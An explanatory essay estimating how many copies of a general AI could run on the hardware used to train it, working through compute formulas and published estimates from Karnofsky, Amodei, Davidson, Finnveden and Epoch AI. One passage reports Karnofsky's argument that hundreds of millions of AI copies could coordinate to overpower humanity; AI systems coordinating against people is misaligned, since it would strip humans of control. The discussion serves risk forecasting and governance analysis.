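# How many copies of a general AI could run on the hardware that trained it

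## Training an AI, running it, and the claim that links them

A general AI (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a skilled human can do. Nobody has built one yet. Training one will take a lot of computer hardware, which the builder can then use to run it. Software copies easily, so with enough hardware the builder could start with thousands or millions of copies, all working at once on different things. Estimates by people who forecast the effects of AI vary widely. For AI built like today's leading systems, they range from hundreds of thousands of copies to hundreds of millions. For an AI that needed as little computation to learn as a human brain does, the number might be a handful.

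### How training works

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict text. A neural network passes data through layers of connected nodes, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Even models considered small have billions of weights.

Before training, the weights are random and the network's output is gibberish. Developers take an enormous body of text and split it into tokens, the units a language model processes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English it averages about three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction better. It repeats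 this over billions or trillions of examples. Whatever the finished network can do with grammar or chemistry comes from these small adjustments, since nobody programs in the rules or facts.

Developers call this stage pre-training. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the network for use by showing it chosen examples of good work, or by letting it attempt problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. Together, the two stages make up the training run.

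All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding, and researchers measure it by counting the floating-point operations, or FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the same survey, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need almost 400 million years to do as many.

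A FLOP count is the total number of operations in a computation. A machine's speed is the number of operations it performs each second, written as FLOP/s. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that used both measures. The order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster is a set of chips connected to work as a single system, usually inside one large data centre. A cluster running at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

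### What training leaves behind, and what running it takes

A training run produces a file containing the final values of the weights. Copying it, like copying any other file, costs almost nothing. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, publishes the weights of its Qwen models for anyone to download. By the end of 2025, the sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 modified versions of these models, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

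Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to lock away, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one user can have at a time. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case for regulating AI through hardware on this difference. A builder can copy a file of weights as many times as it likes, but the number of copies it can run depends on its chips.

To run a copy, an operator loads the weights onto chips and supplies some text, such as a question or a task description. The network computes the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. Engineers call this inference. In today's LLMs, the weights normally stay fixed during inference. Other software can turn some of the output into computer commands, which is how an LLM can write a program, run it and fix what fails. Many recent models also generate long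 intermediate reasoning before the visible answer, and those tokens take computation too.

A copy is one running instance of the trained AI. The number of copies depends on how fast each one runs, because the same chips might run roughly half as many instances at twice the speed. The natural convention is to count copies that each work at the pace of one human worker.

At that pace, running one copy of an LLM takes far less computation than training it did. The main reason is that training processes trillions of tokens, while a single copy processes only as much as one worker would read, think and write. Training also requires computing corrections to the weights for each token. In total, though, most AI computation now goes into running models, according to Sastry and colleagues, because popular services answer requests from enormous numbers of people. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud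 business that running models made up 90% of its workload.

### The claim

If training a general AI takes far more computation than running one copy, then hardware that can train it in a few months can also run many copies as soon as training ends. The builder doesn't need to buy more hardware first.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, compared AI to Microsoft Windows, which cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs a user very little to run. He estimated that whoever created the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". This estimate is a total of copies multiplied by time, so the number that could run at once depends on how long the training took.

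Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the number to argue that even AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity if enough of them coordinated against it. He estimated that several hundred million is roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Earlier writers had mostly worried about an AI vastly more intelligent than any person.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, discusses the risks of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). By his definition, such an AI is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and the resources used to train it "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of it". He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world around 2027, a question that would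 have much less force if only a few copies could run.

Both writers start from a particular kind of AI. Amodei expects powerful AI to resemble today's LLMs, but allows that its design might be different. Karnofsky uses a framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts when transformative AI might arrive. In that framework, training an AI takes much more computing power than running it. The rest of the argument depends on this premise, which is sound for LLMs but much less clearly true for every possible way of building a general AI.

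### Why the number matters

The number of copies determines how much work a new general AI can do in its first weeks, before its builder gets more hardware. If the copies work full time at a human pace, five of them would do 20 weeks of work in four weeks, which might not be enough to finish one modest research project. A million copies would do about 77,000 years of work in the same time.

The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. *Counting AGIs* (2024), an essay on such estimates, likens adding a hundred million general AIs, each as productive as a typical worker, to doubling that workforce, though the increase would be about three quarters. No country has ever added workers on that scale within weeks.

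A million copies of an AI would probably achieve less than a million times what one copy does, at least on many kinds of task, and nobody knows how much less. Searching a large body of software for security holes divides well among many workers, but a clinical trial has to wait for its patients, however many workers it has. Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit what his millions of instances get done.

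The number of copies would not stay at the first count. Karnofsky calls that count "just a starting point" because copies doing paid work could earn money to rent more machines, and copies doing research could find ways to run more copies on the existing ones. But renting more machines requires finding spare chips and agreeing on a price. Until then, the training hardware may be most of what the builder has, and the builder could use that time very differently with a million copies than with five.

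### Brain-like AGI and the counter-claim

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects general AI to come from a different kind of algorithm, one that uses principles of learning and thinking similar to those of the human brain. He calls such an AI brain-like AGI. According to his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, learns from scratch. Older structures, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, supply the innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. This is a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system builds a model of the world, uses it to plan, and learns to prefer whatever brings reward. A brain-like AGI would do this on ordinary chips, with a reward function that its programmers had written, and would keep learning as it worked.

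Byrnes has in mind programmers who understand what the brain's learning methods accomplish and then write code that does the same thing efficiently. The result would be quite different from an LLM, whose abilities Byrnes thinks come almost entirely from imitating human text, and from a neuron-by-neuron simulation of a brain.

The number of copies depends on how much computation training takes. Training takes more computation than a year's use for both brains and LLMs, but the ratio is far smaller for brains. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent twenty-year-old engineer takes only about twenty times the computation of one year of the adult's work, compared with Karnofsky's ratio of several hundred million. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that one consumer gaming chip, or something like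 it, would be enough both to train a human-level AI and to run it at human speed.

If so, a builder who trained the AI on the minimum hardware could then run only one copy, or at most a few. The counter-claim is that an AI that is cheap to train would not leave its builder with enough hardware to run many copies. A builder in a hurry could run more, because finishing the same training sooner takes more chips, and those chips would still be there afterwards.

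Byrnes's own conclusion is that cheap training would let many people build such an AI. He expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to do so, which means governments could watch every giant data centre and still miss most of these actors. There could therefore be many builders even if each could run only a few copies.

No brain-like AGI exists, and researchers disagree about whether one ever will. The underlying neuroscience is also unsettled. Byrnes writes that dozens of theories compete to explain what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations based on them are still toy models. Some computational neuroscientists, such as Randall O'Reilly, support his view that the cortex learns from scratch. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker would mostly reject it, because they think evolution gave the brain much specialised machinery. If they are right,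 a childhood is only the last part of the brain's training, and a programmer who started from nothing might have to reproduce the earlier part as well.

LLMs could also become general AI before anyone works out how the brain learns. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance see LLMs as on a continuous path to AI well beyond human ability. He thinks they are mistaken but says he could be wrong. His range for brain-like AGI of superhuman ability is 5 to 25 years, though he says it might take less than 5 or more than 25.

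## How to calculate the number of copies

The calculation needs three inputs. Training compute (C) is the total number of operations in the final training run, in FLOP. Training time (T) is how long that run lasts, in seconds. Running compute (R) is the number of operations per second that one copy needs, in FLOP/s.

A cluster that performs C operations in T seconds works at an average speed of C / T. Suppose the builder switches the whole cluster to running copies when training ends, and the chips keep working at that speed. Each copy takes up R of it, so the number of copies that can run at once (N) is:

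N = C / (T × R)

For example, a cluster that performs 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, averages 10¹⁹ operations per second. If one copy needs 10¹³ operations per second, the cluster can run a million copies.

C / T is the speed the cluster actually reached, which is well below its chips' theoretical peak. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, calculates training compute as training time × number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve, and the guide suggests 30% for large language models. Chips run below peak speed mostly because they have to wait for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, uses the same kind of division. It calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task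 by dividing the computing power available for that task by the amount each worker needs.

The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running copies as at training, which is often false. It also assumes that the developer switches all of the training hardware to running copies, though the developer might prefer to start training the next model. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer trying to keep costs down should use about as much compute for running models as for training them. Such a developer would already have a second set of chips with roughly the same capacity and could run about N copies on them while training continued, but only by taking those chips away from existing customers.

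### Copies at once and copy-years

The number of copies running at once is easy to confuse with the total amount of running that the training compute would pay for. That total is the training-to-running ratio, C / (R × 1 year), and its unit is the copy-year, one copy running for one year. Training time doesn't appear in it. The two quantities are related by:

N = training-to-running ratio × (1 year / T)

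N equals the ratio only if training takes a year. With a ratio of one million, a builder that trained for six months could run two million copies at once, and one that trained for three months could run four million. Finishing in half the time takes a cluster twice as large, which can run twice as many copies. Training a frontier language model typically takes several months, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), so N is usually a few times the ratio.

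Karnofsky's "several hundred million" is a number of copy-years. In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time. A year is about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is 317 million copy-years, which he rounds to 300 million.

He doesn't give a training time. If training took 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, the number of copies at once would be:

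N = 10³⁰ / (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.2 billion copies

After 100 days, these copies would have used as much compute as the training run did. They could keep running after that, since the cluster would still be there.

Karnofsky's comparison with the world's working-age population requires the number of copies running at once, so his figure of 5–10% is right only if training takes about a year. If training takes 100 days, the copies would equal almost a quarter of that population.

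But training in 100 days would take an enormous cluster. In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Lukas Finnveden (2023) put the combined speed of the world's AI chips at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Performing 10³⁰ operations in 100 days would take nearly 30 times that speed, and even a year-long run would take about eight times that speed. Karnofsky has in mind an AI built around 2036, when there should be far more chips.

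The value of R also greatly affects the result. Karnofsky uses 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. Changing only R to that estimate would cut the number of copies from 1.2 billion to 120 million, though he notes that using all of the report's central assumptions would make his total larger.

### The formula for a language model

For an LLM, we can calculate both C and R from the compute needed to process one token. Let P be the number of parameters (nearly all of which are weights), D the number of tokens processed in training, and r the number of tokens one copy processes per second.

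To process a token, the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or about 2P per token, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how to correct the weights. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass did. The total is therefore about 6P per token, and *CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, derives the same figure. This gives:

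C ≈ 6 × P × D

R ≈ 2 × P × r

N ≈ (6 × P × D) / (T × 2 × P × r) = 3D / (r × T)

The number of parameters cancels. A bigger model takes more compute per token to run, but training compute per token rises by the same factor, so its training cluster has to be bigger too. During training, the cluster processed D tokens in T seconds. Running the model takes a third as much compute per token as training it, so the same cluster can process 3D / T tokens per second. If each copy uses r tokens per second, the cluster can run 3D / (Tr) copies.

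A person typically reads about five words, or roughly seven tokens, per second, so ten tokens per second is a reasonable round number for a human pace. The table below uses that pace, 20 trillion training tokens and a training time of 10⁷ seconds for two models of different sizes.

| | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
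| Speed of the training cluster (C / T) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Running compute (R) | 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s |
| Copies at once (N) | 600,000 | 600,000 |

Developers of the most advanced models rarely publish these inputs, but the AI company Reflection published them for Beam, a model built mainly for coding and reasoning. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 chips. At ten tokens per second, the formula gives about 3.8 million copies, six times the number in the table, mostly because the training time was so short. At 50 tokens per second, it gives about 750,000.

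Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. This doesn't affect the number of copies, because P is the number of parameters in use and cancels out.

The Beam figures also show why the calculation should start from C / T rather than the chips' peak speed. The chips had a combined peak speed of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but averaged only about 13% of that over the 21.9 days, which included crashes, restarts and 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for something else. Starting from the peak speed would give almost six million copies at 50 tokens per second instead of 750,000. Even 750,000 is too high for real use. Reflection's measurements of how fast its chips generate text imply between 56,000 and 155,000 copies at that speed. The number is lower partly because memory limits text generation and leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity idle.

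The formula 3D / (r × T) fits pre-training best. In much of post-training, the model also has to generate the attempts it learns from, so training no longer takes six operations per parameter for each token. For a run with a lot of this kind of training, C / (T × R) is safer. Reflection spent about four weeks on this kind of training, using roughly 10,500 chips, about four-fifths of which were running the model rather than updating it. The system had 110,000 attempts in progress at once, so Reflection was already running something like 110,000 copies before training had finished, though the report doesn't give their speed.

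The cancellation is only approximate, because Kaplan and colleagues leave out the computation used to compare each new token with earlier ones. This computation grows with the length of the text. It was only about 2% of the total in Beam's pre-training. But in a standard network that represents each token with 10,000 numbers, Kaplan and colleagues' formula implies that it would equal all the other computation once the text reached about 120,000 tokens. If copies worked on texts that long after training on much shorter ones, R would roughly double and the number of copies would halve. Many newer designs, including Beam's, reduce this computation by having most layers compare each token only with nearby earlier ones.

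### Which savings change the count

Suppose researchers get the same abilities from a model with half as many parameters, trained on the same number of tokens. Training the model and running each copy would then take half as much compute. A builder who still trains for four months would need only half the hardware, and that hardware would run the same number of copies as before. Faster chips don't change the count either, since the builder would need fewer of them. These improvements could let smaller companies build a general AI, and each would still start with as many copies as a large company would have had without them.

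This holds only for a given training time. A builder who already owned the larger cluster could use all of it to finish training in two months instead of four, and could then run twice as many copies.

Needing less training data, by contrast, lowers the count. If a model can learn the same things from half as many tokens, training takes half the compute but running a copy takes as much as before, so the count halves. With a thousandth of the data, the 600,000 copies in the table would become 600. Finnveden says his conclusions hold as long as AI doesn't become much better at learning from limited data. An extreme case would be an AI that learned from as little experience as a person does.

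The calculation uses the number of tokens processed in training, including repeats. Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens came from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, some of which the model processed several times. A developer that runs short of text and repeats what it has therefore doesn't reduce the count.

Techniques that reduce the compute needed to run a model, but not to train it, raise the number of copies. Finnveden mentions storing the weights with fewer digits, which harms a finished model less than one still in training, and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Long reasoning before answering lowers the number, because each copy uses more tokens to do the same work.

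Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run each copy by training a smaller model on more data. Epoch AI reports that this can cut running compute by a factor of about five at most, and that it takes about 16 times as much training compute. A developer that kept the same training time would need a cluster 16 times as large, which could run about 80 times as many copies. If it kept the same cluster instead, training would take 16 times as long and it could run only five times as many copies.

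### Why larger training runs give more copies

The size of the model cancels out of the calculation, but developers tend to train larger models on more data, and more data raises the count. Finnveden, then at Open Philanthropy, therefore argues that the more expensive an AI is to train, the more copies its training cluster can run.

He relies on research by DeepMind on a model called Chinchilla, which suggested that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of compute. With D = 20P, the formula becomes N = 60P / (r × T), and training compute is 6 × P × 20P, or 120P². A builder with 100 times as much compute would therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data, and could run ten times as many copies after the same training time.

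Finnveden states his results in tokens per second rather than copies. Training a model with 10¹⁴ parameters for a year would leave its builder with enough hardware to process about 200 million tokens per second, or about two billion for a model with 10¹⁵ parameters. If each copy processes ten tokens per second, that is enough for 20 million copies of the smaller model or 200 million of the larger one. A year is long for a training run. Finnveden cites an estimate that runs will probably stay under 14 or 15 months, because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and algorithms.

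The smaller of these two models would take about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP to train, almost the same as Karnofsky's AI. But that much compute would run it for only about 20 million copy-years, compared with 300 million for Karnofsky's AI, because each copy needs more compute to run. An LLM with 10¹⁴ parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to process ten tokens per second, 20 times what Karnofsky assumed.

Finnveden also considers the possibility that an AI needs much more training to learn long tasks, because each example takes a long time to play out. Training would then require more compute without increasing the compute needed to run the AI. If each example lasted an hour, the hardware that trained a model with 10¹⁴ parameters in three months could run it at about a trillion tokens per second. This is his most speculative case, since it depends on how much long experience an AI needs.

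How fast the number of copies grows depends on how developers divide extra compute between model size and data. If they spent all of it on size, the number wouldn't grow. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of it on size, with data growing as training compute to the power 0.27. Under that rule, 100 times as much compute would give only about 3.5 times as many copies, compared with ten times under the Chinchilla rule. More recent models can use far more data. Beam's pre-training, for example, used about 1,000 tokens for each parameter in use, 50 times the Chinchilla figure.

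Finnveden then estimates a minimum for the whole world. He assumes that a quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023, with a combined peak speed of 10²¹ FLOP/s, run at half that speed for a year to train one model according to the Chinchilla rule. The model would have about 1.1 × 10¹³ parameters. The same chips could then process about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

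If human-level AI needed a smaller training run, each token would take less compute, and those chips could run more copies. If it needed a larger run, the training cluster would have to be bigger. Finnveden concludes that the world could run at least that many copies either way. After a small run, however, most of the chips would belong to someone other than the AI's developer. He also thinks a quarter of the world's chips is probably too high, because many of them don't have enough memory to run such a large model efficiently.

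## Published estimates for large language models

Finnveden's figure of 500,000 copies is a minimum for the whole world. Most other published estimates are for the company that builds the AI and range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of copies. Much of the difference comes from how many tokens per second each author counts as one person's work and how they expect models to grow.

### Estimates based on existing models

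Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 could run on the hardware that trained it. OpenAI hasn't published the inputs, so he had to guess them. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over about four months, which means the cluster averaged 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He estimated the model's size using the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 500 billion parameters and therefore about 10¹² FLOP per token. On these assumptions, the cluster could process three million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each.

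Another version of his calculation uses 1.5 operations per parameter for each token instead of two, and assumes that training takes 1.5 times as much compute because some training examples are long tasks. Together these changes raise the count by about 40%, to 424,000.

GPT-4 was probably built differently from the model Davidson had in mind. *Counting AGIs* uses a training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a widely believed figure of 1.76 trillion parameters, of which perhaps a tenth are used for each token. With a 100-day training run, those inputs give about 690,000 copies at ten tokens per second. If every parameter were used for every token, they would give only 69,000. Davidson's figure lies between the two, so his guess about the model's size doesn't seem to have caused a large error.

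He then assumed that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters and train on ten times as much data. On that assumption, OpenAI could run 3 million copies of GPT-5 on the hardware that trained it, and 30 million copies of GPT-6. In a longer report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson explains that he cares about the count as well as the ability of a single copy because an AI that does a job as well as a professional can fully automate the job only if there are enough copies to replace everyone who does it.

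Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, estimated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do around 70 such runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. By Davidson's method, the site could therefore run about 21 million copies of GPT-4. But a company would build such a site to train a larger model. If it used 70 times GPT-4's training compute and followed the Chinchilla rule, the new model would have about eight times as many parameters as GPT-4, and the site could run about 2.5 million copies of it.

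*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) bases its estimate on the number of chips used for training instead of on training compute. A compute overhang means that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody writes the software for them. The estimate is for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and one H100 can generate about 2,000 tokens per second with it, so the whole cluster could generate about 48 million tokens per second.

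The post allows each copy 40 tokens per second but divides by 30, which gives 1.6 million copies. A commenter noticed the error, and the correct result is 1.2 million. At ten tokens per second, the result would be 4.8 million, or 16 times Davidson's figure for GPT-4.

The count is high because the cluster was very large for a model of this size. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at 30% utilisation the cluster could train the model in about ten days. The formula 3D / (r × T) then gives 1.3 million copies at 40 tokens per second, very close to the corrected figure. A smaller cluster that took four months to train the same model could run only about 110,000 copies. Meta was also training a model with 400 billion parameters at the time. If speed falls in proportion to size, the same 24,000 chips could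 run only about 210,000 copies of the larger model.

Commenters mostly accepted the number but disagreed about what would follow from it. devrandom argued that a million copies would cooperate better than a million people, because the copies have identical weights and an improvement to one can be given to all. One reply was that identical copies could share blind spots. Another was that combining many runs of the models then available had made them only slightly more intelligent, so a large group of AIs might resemble a large company, which does far more work than one employee but isn't much smarter.

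### Forecasts for more powerful models

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that companies would be able to run many millions of general AIs, perhaps equivalent to 100 million people, and soon afterwards run them at more than ten times human speed. His estimate covers all the chips that a company uses to run its models, which may be more than the number that trained the latest one. He also assumes that a person's inner monologue runs at only 100 tokens per minute, or about 1.7 per second. At Davidson's ten per second, his count would be one sixth as high.

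Aschenbrenner expected that the chips of 2027 could generate as many tokens every day as the internet contains. A 2024 prediction market on this claim set the threshold at 30 trillion tokens a day, or about 350 million per second. That would match the output of about 208 million people at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute per person, or 35 million at Davidson's rate of 600.

Amodei first wrote of "millions of instances" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and he repeated the passage word for word in 2026. He doesn't show a calculation, and says only that the number matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He describes each instance as working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so one million instances would equal 10 million to 100 million copies working at human speed, which is much closer to Aschenbrenner's figure.

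*Counting AGIs* compares several methods of estimating the number of copies. For 2030, it uses Epoch AI's projection that the largest possible training run would take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Completing that run in 100 days requires a cluster averaging 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. The first four methods differ in the amount of compute assumed necessary to run the trained model. The table gives the number of copies for each method, at ten tokens per second where the method uses tokens.

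| Method | Assumption | Copies in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed ratio | Training takes 900 billion times as much compute as processing one token, as it did for GPT-3 | 10,000 |
| 2. Flat cost | Processing a token takes no more compute than it did for GPT-4 | 8.6 billion |
| 3. Human brain | Each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 23 million |
| 4. Chips | The company has the equivalent of 102 million H100s, each generating 2.56 tokens per second | 26 million |

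The first two methods differ by a factor of almost a million because one assumes a fixed ratio of 900 billion between the compute used to train a model and the compute needed to run it for one token. Training an LLM takes three times as much compute per token as running it, so this ratio means that every future model trains on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did, and all the extra compute goes into making the model bigger. This is already false, since Reflection trained Beam on almost 80 times as many tokens. The essay also applies the method with GPT-4's ratio, which it gives as 59.7 billion, although dividing its own inputs gives about 6 trillion. It calls the fixed-ratio method its least appealing.

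Method 2 goes to the other extreme and assumes that the compute needed to process a token never rises. This would mean that the model never gets bigger and all the extra training compute goes into data, unless researchers find large savings that apply only to running models. Aschenbrenner defends the assumption on the grounds that OpenAI's prices didn't rise between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The method's starting point is also doubtful. It takes an estimate that ChatGPT was producing about 9 million tokens per second in 2024, which measures customers' use across all of OpenAI's chips, and scales it up with the size of the training run.

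If the developer followed the Chinchilla rule instead, the 2030 cluster could run about 28 million copies.

That is close to the results of methods 3 and 4, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all of them rely on the same projection of computing power. Method 3 is Karnofsky's method with ten times the running compute. It uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a figure from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, who thought this would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. A Chinchilla-style model of that size happens to need about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at ten tokens per second, so it gives almost the same answer. Method 4 starts from an estimate that one H100 could generate 256 tokens per second with GPT-4, then divides by 100 for a model with 100 times as many parameters. According to the essay, the count might be about three times higher if future chips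 could also move data faster.

The fifth method adjusts the others for an AI that needs more or fewer tokens than a person to do the same work. The essay calls this "capabilities per token". At a value of 0.001, the AI needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, perhaps because it makes mistakes and has to correct them. But the formula is wrong as printed:

Compute ÷ (Inference per AGI × Capabilities per Token) = AGI Population

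Dividing by 0.001 would make the population 1,000 times larger, when it should be 1,000 times smaller. The term belongs on the other side of the division:

AGI Population = Compute × Capabilities per Token ÷ Inference per AGI

With this correction, 28 million copies would become 28,000. The essay's explanation and its discussion of the results both describe the effect in the correct direction, so the mistake may be only in the formula.

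The essay concludes that the first general AIs would probably be equivalent to between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of professionals, and most of its methods give results in the upper part of that range. The simple average of its estimates is 2.8 billion, well above the range, because it includes training runs projected as far ahead as 2040 and a few very large estimates dominate it. Leaving out the ten highest and ten lowest estimates reduces the average to 61 million. The essay then adjusts for factors such as round-the-clock work and more than one company building a general AI, which multiply both averages by about 24. The range is more useful than the averages, but it also depends heavily on the year in which somebody builds the AI. Byrnes has criticised the essay for counting only the builder's own hardware.

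### How many tokens make one worker

*Counting AGIs* puts human typing speed at about 52 words per minute and reading speed at about 238, or 1.2 and 5.3 tokens per second at three quarters of a word per token. Typing speed doesn't include thoughts a person never writes down. Davidson uses ten tokens per second, deliberately overestimating the total that one person reads, thinks, says and writes.

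In an essay for Epoch AI, *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that humans think at about 380 words per minute, or 8.4 tokens per second. They doubted that a token of human thought is worth the same as a token from an LLM, so they also used results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, it would need 28 to 280 tokens per second to keep up with one programmer.

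The choice matters a lot. Here is what each would mean for Davidson's GPT-4 cluster, which could process three million tokens per second:

| What counts as one human | Tokens per second | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.2 | 2.6 million |
| Inner monologue (Aschenbrenner) | 1.7 | 1.8 million |
| Reading | 5.3 | 570,000 |
| Thinking (Denain and colleagues) | 8.4 | 360,000 |
| Reading, thinking, speaking and writing (Davidson) | 10 | 300,000 |
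| The "compute overhang" post's speed | 40 | 75,000 |
| GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks | 28–280 | 11,000–110,000 |
| Brain computation, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 3,000 |

For the same hardware and model, counting copies by typing speed gives almost 900 times as many as counting them by brain computation. The count based on brain computation is so low because Davidson's GPT-4 needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s to produce ten tokens per second, a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

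METR's tasks seem the best guide to how much work gets done, since they compare an AI and a person on the same job. But they cover only software, and the ratio could be very different for other kinds of work. Denain and colleagues mention translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest. A later model might also need far fewer or far more tokens than GPT-5 for the same programming task.

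*Counting AGIs* allows a factor of three because a copy can work 24 hours a day and a person works about eight. The factor is 4.2 if the person works a 40-hour week. Some estimates include this factor implicitly, so a figure in "workers" may be three or four times as high as the equivalent number of copies running at once.

### A test on a recent open model

Arcee AI, a small US company, has published most of the figures needed to apply the formula to its open model Trinity Large. The *Trinity-Large-Preview* page lists more than 17 trillion training tokens (D), and The Decoder reported that training took 33 days (T) on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips. At ten tokens per second per copy (r), 3D / (r × T) gives about 1.8 million copies. Trinity Large is not a general AI, but Arcee spent only about $20 million on the project.

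Checking this against real machines requires a serving speed, the rate at which chips generate text for users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this speed for another open model, Kimi K2.6, on Nvidia chips of the same generation. Epoch AI calculated theoretical speeds, then corrected them using 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The theoretical speeds were five times too high on average, though the error was smaller in the runs that produced the most text.

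After the correction, Epoch AI estimated that the world's 3.4 million chips of this kind could generate 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi, if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input and asked for 1,000 tokens of output. Longer inputs reduced this to 6 billion, and then to 500 million. Arcee's 2,048 chips are about 0.06% of the total, so their share would be:

| | Copies at ten tokens per second |
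|---|---|
| Formula, for Trinity Large | 1.8 million |
| Kimi, 8,000 tokens of input per request | 1.2 million |
| Kimi, 25,000 tokens of input per request | 360,000 |
| Kimi, 128,000 tokens of input per request | 30,000 |

This test is rough because it combines training figures for Trinity Large with speeds for Kimi. Trinity Large uses about 13 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion, so it would probably run faster, at least on short texts. For those, the hardware might run about three million copies, more than the formula predicts.

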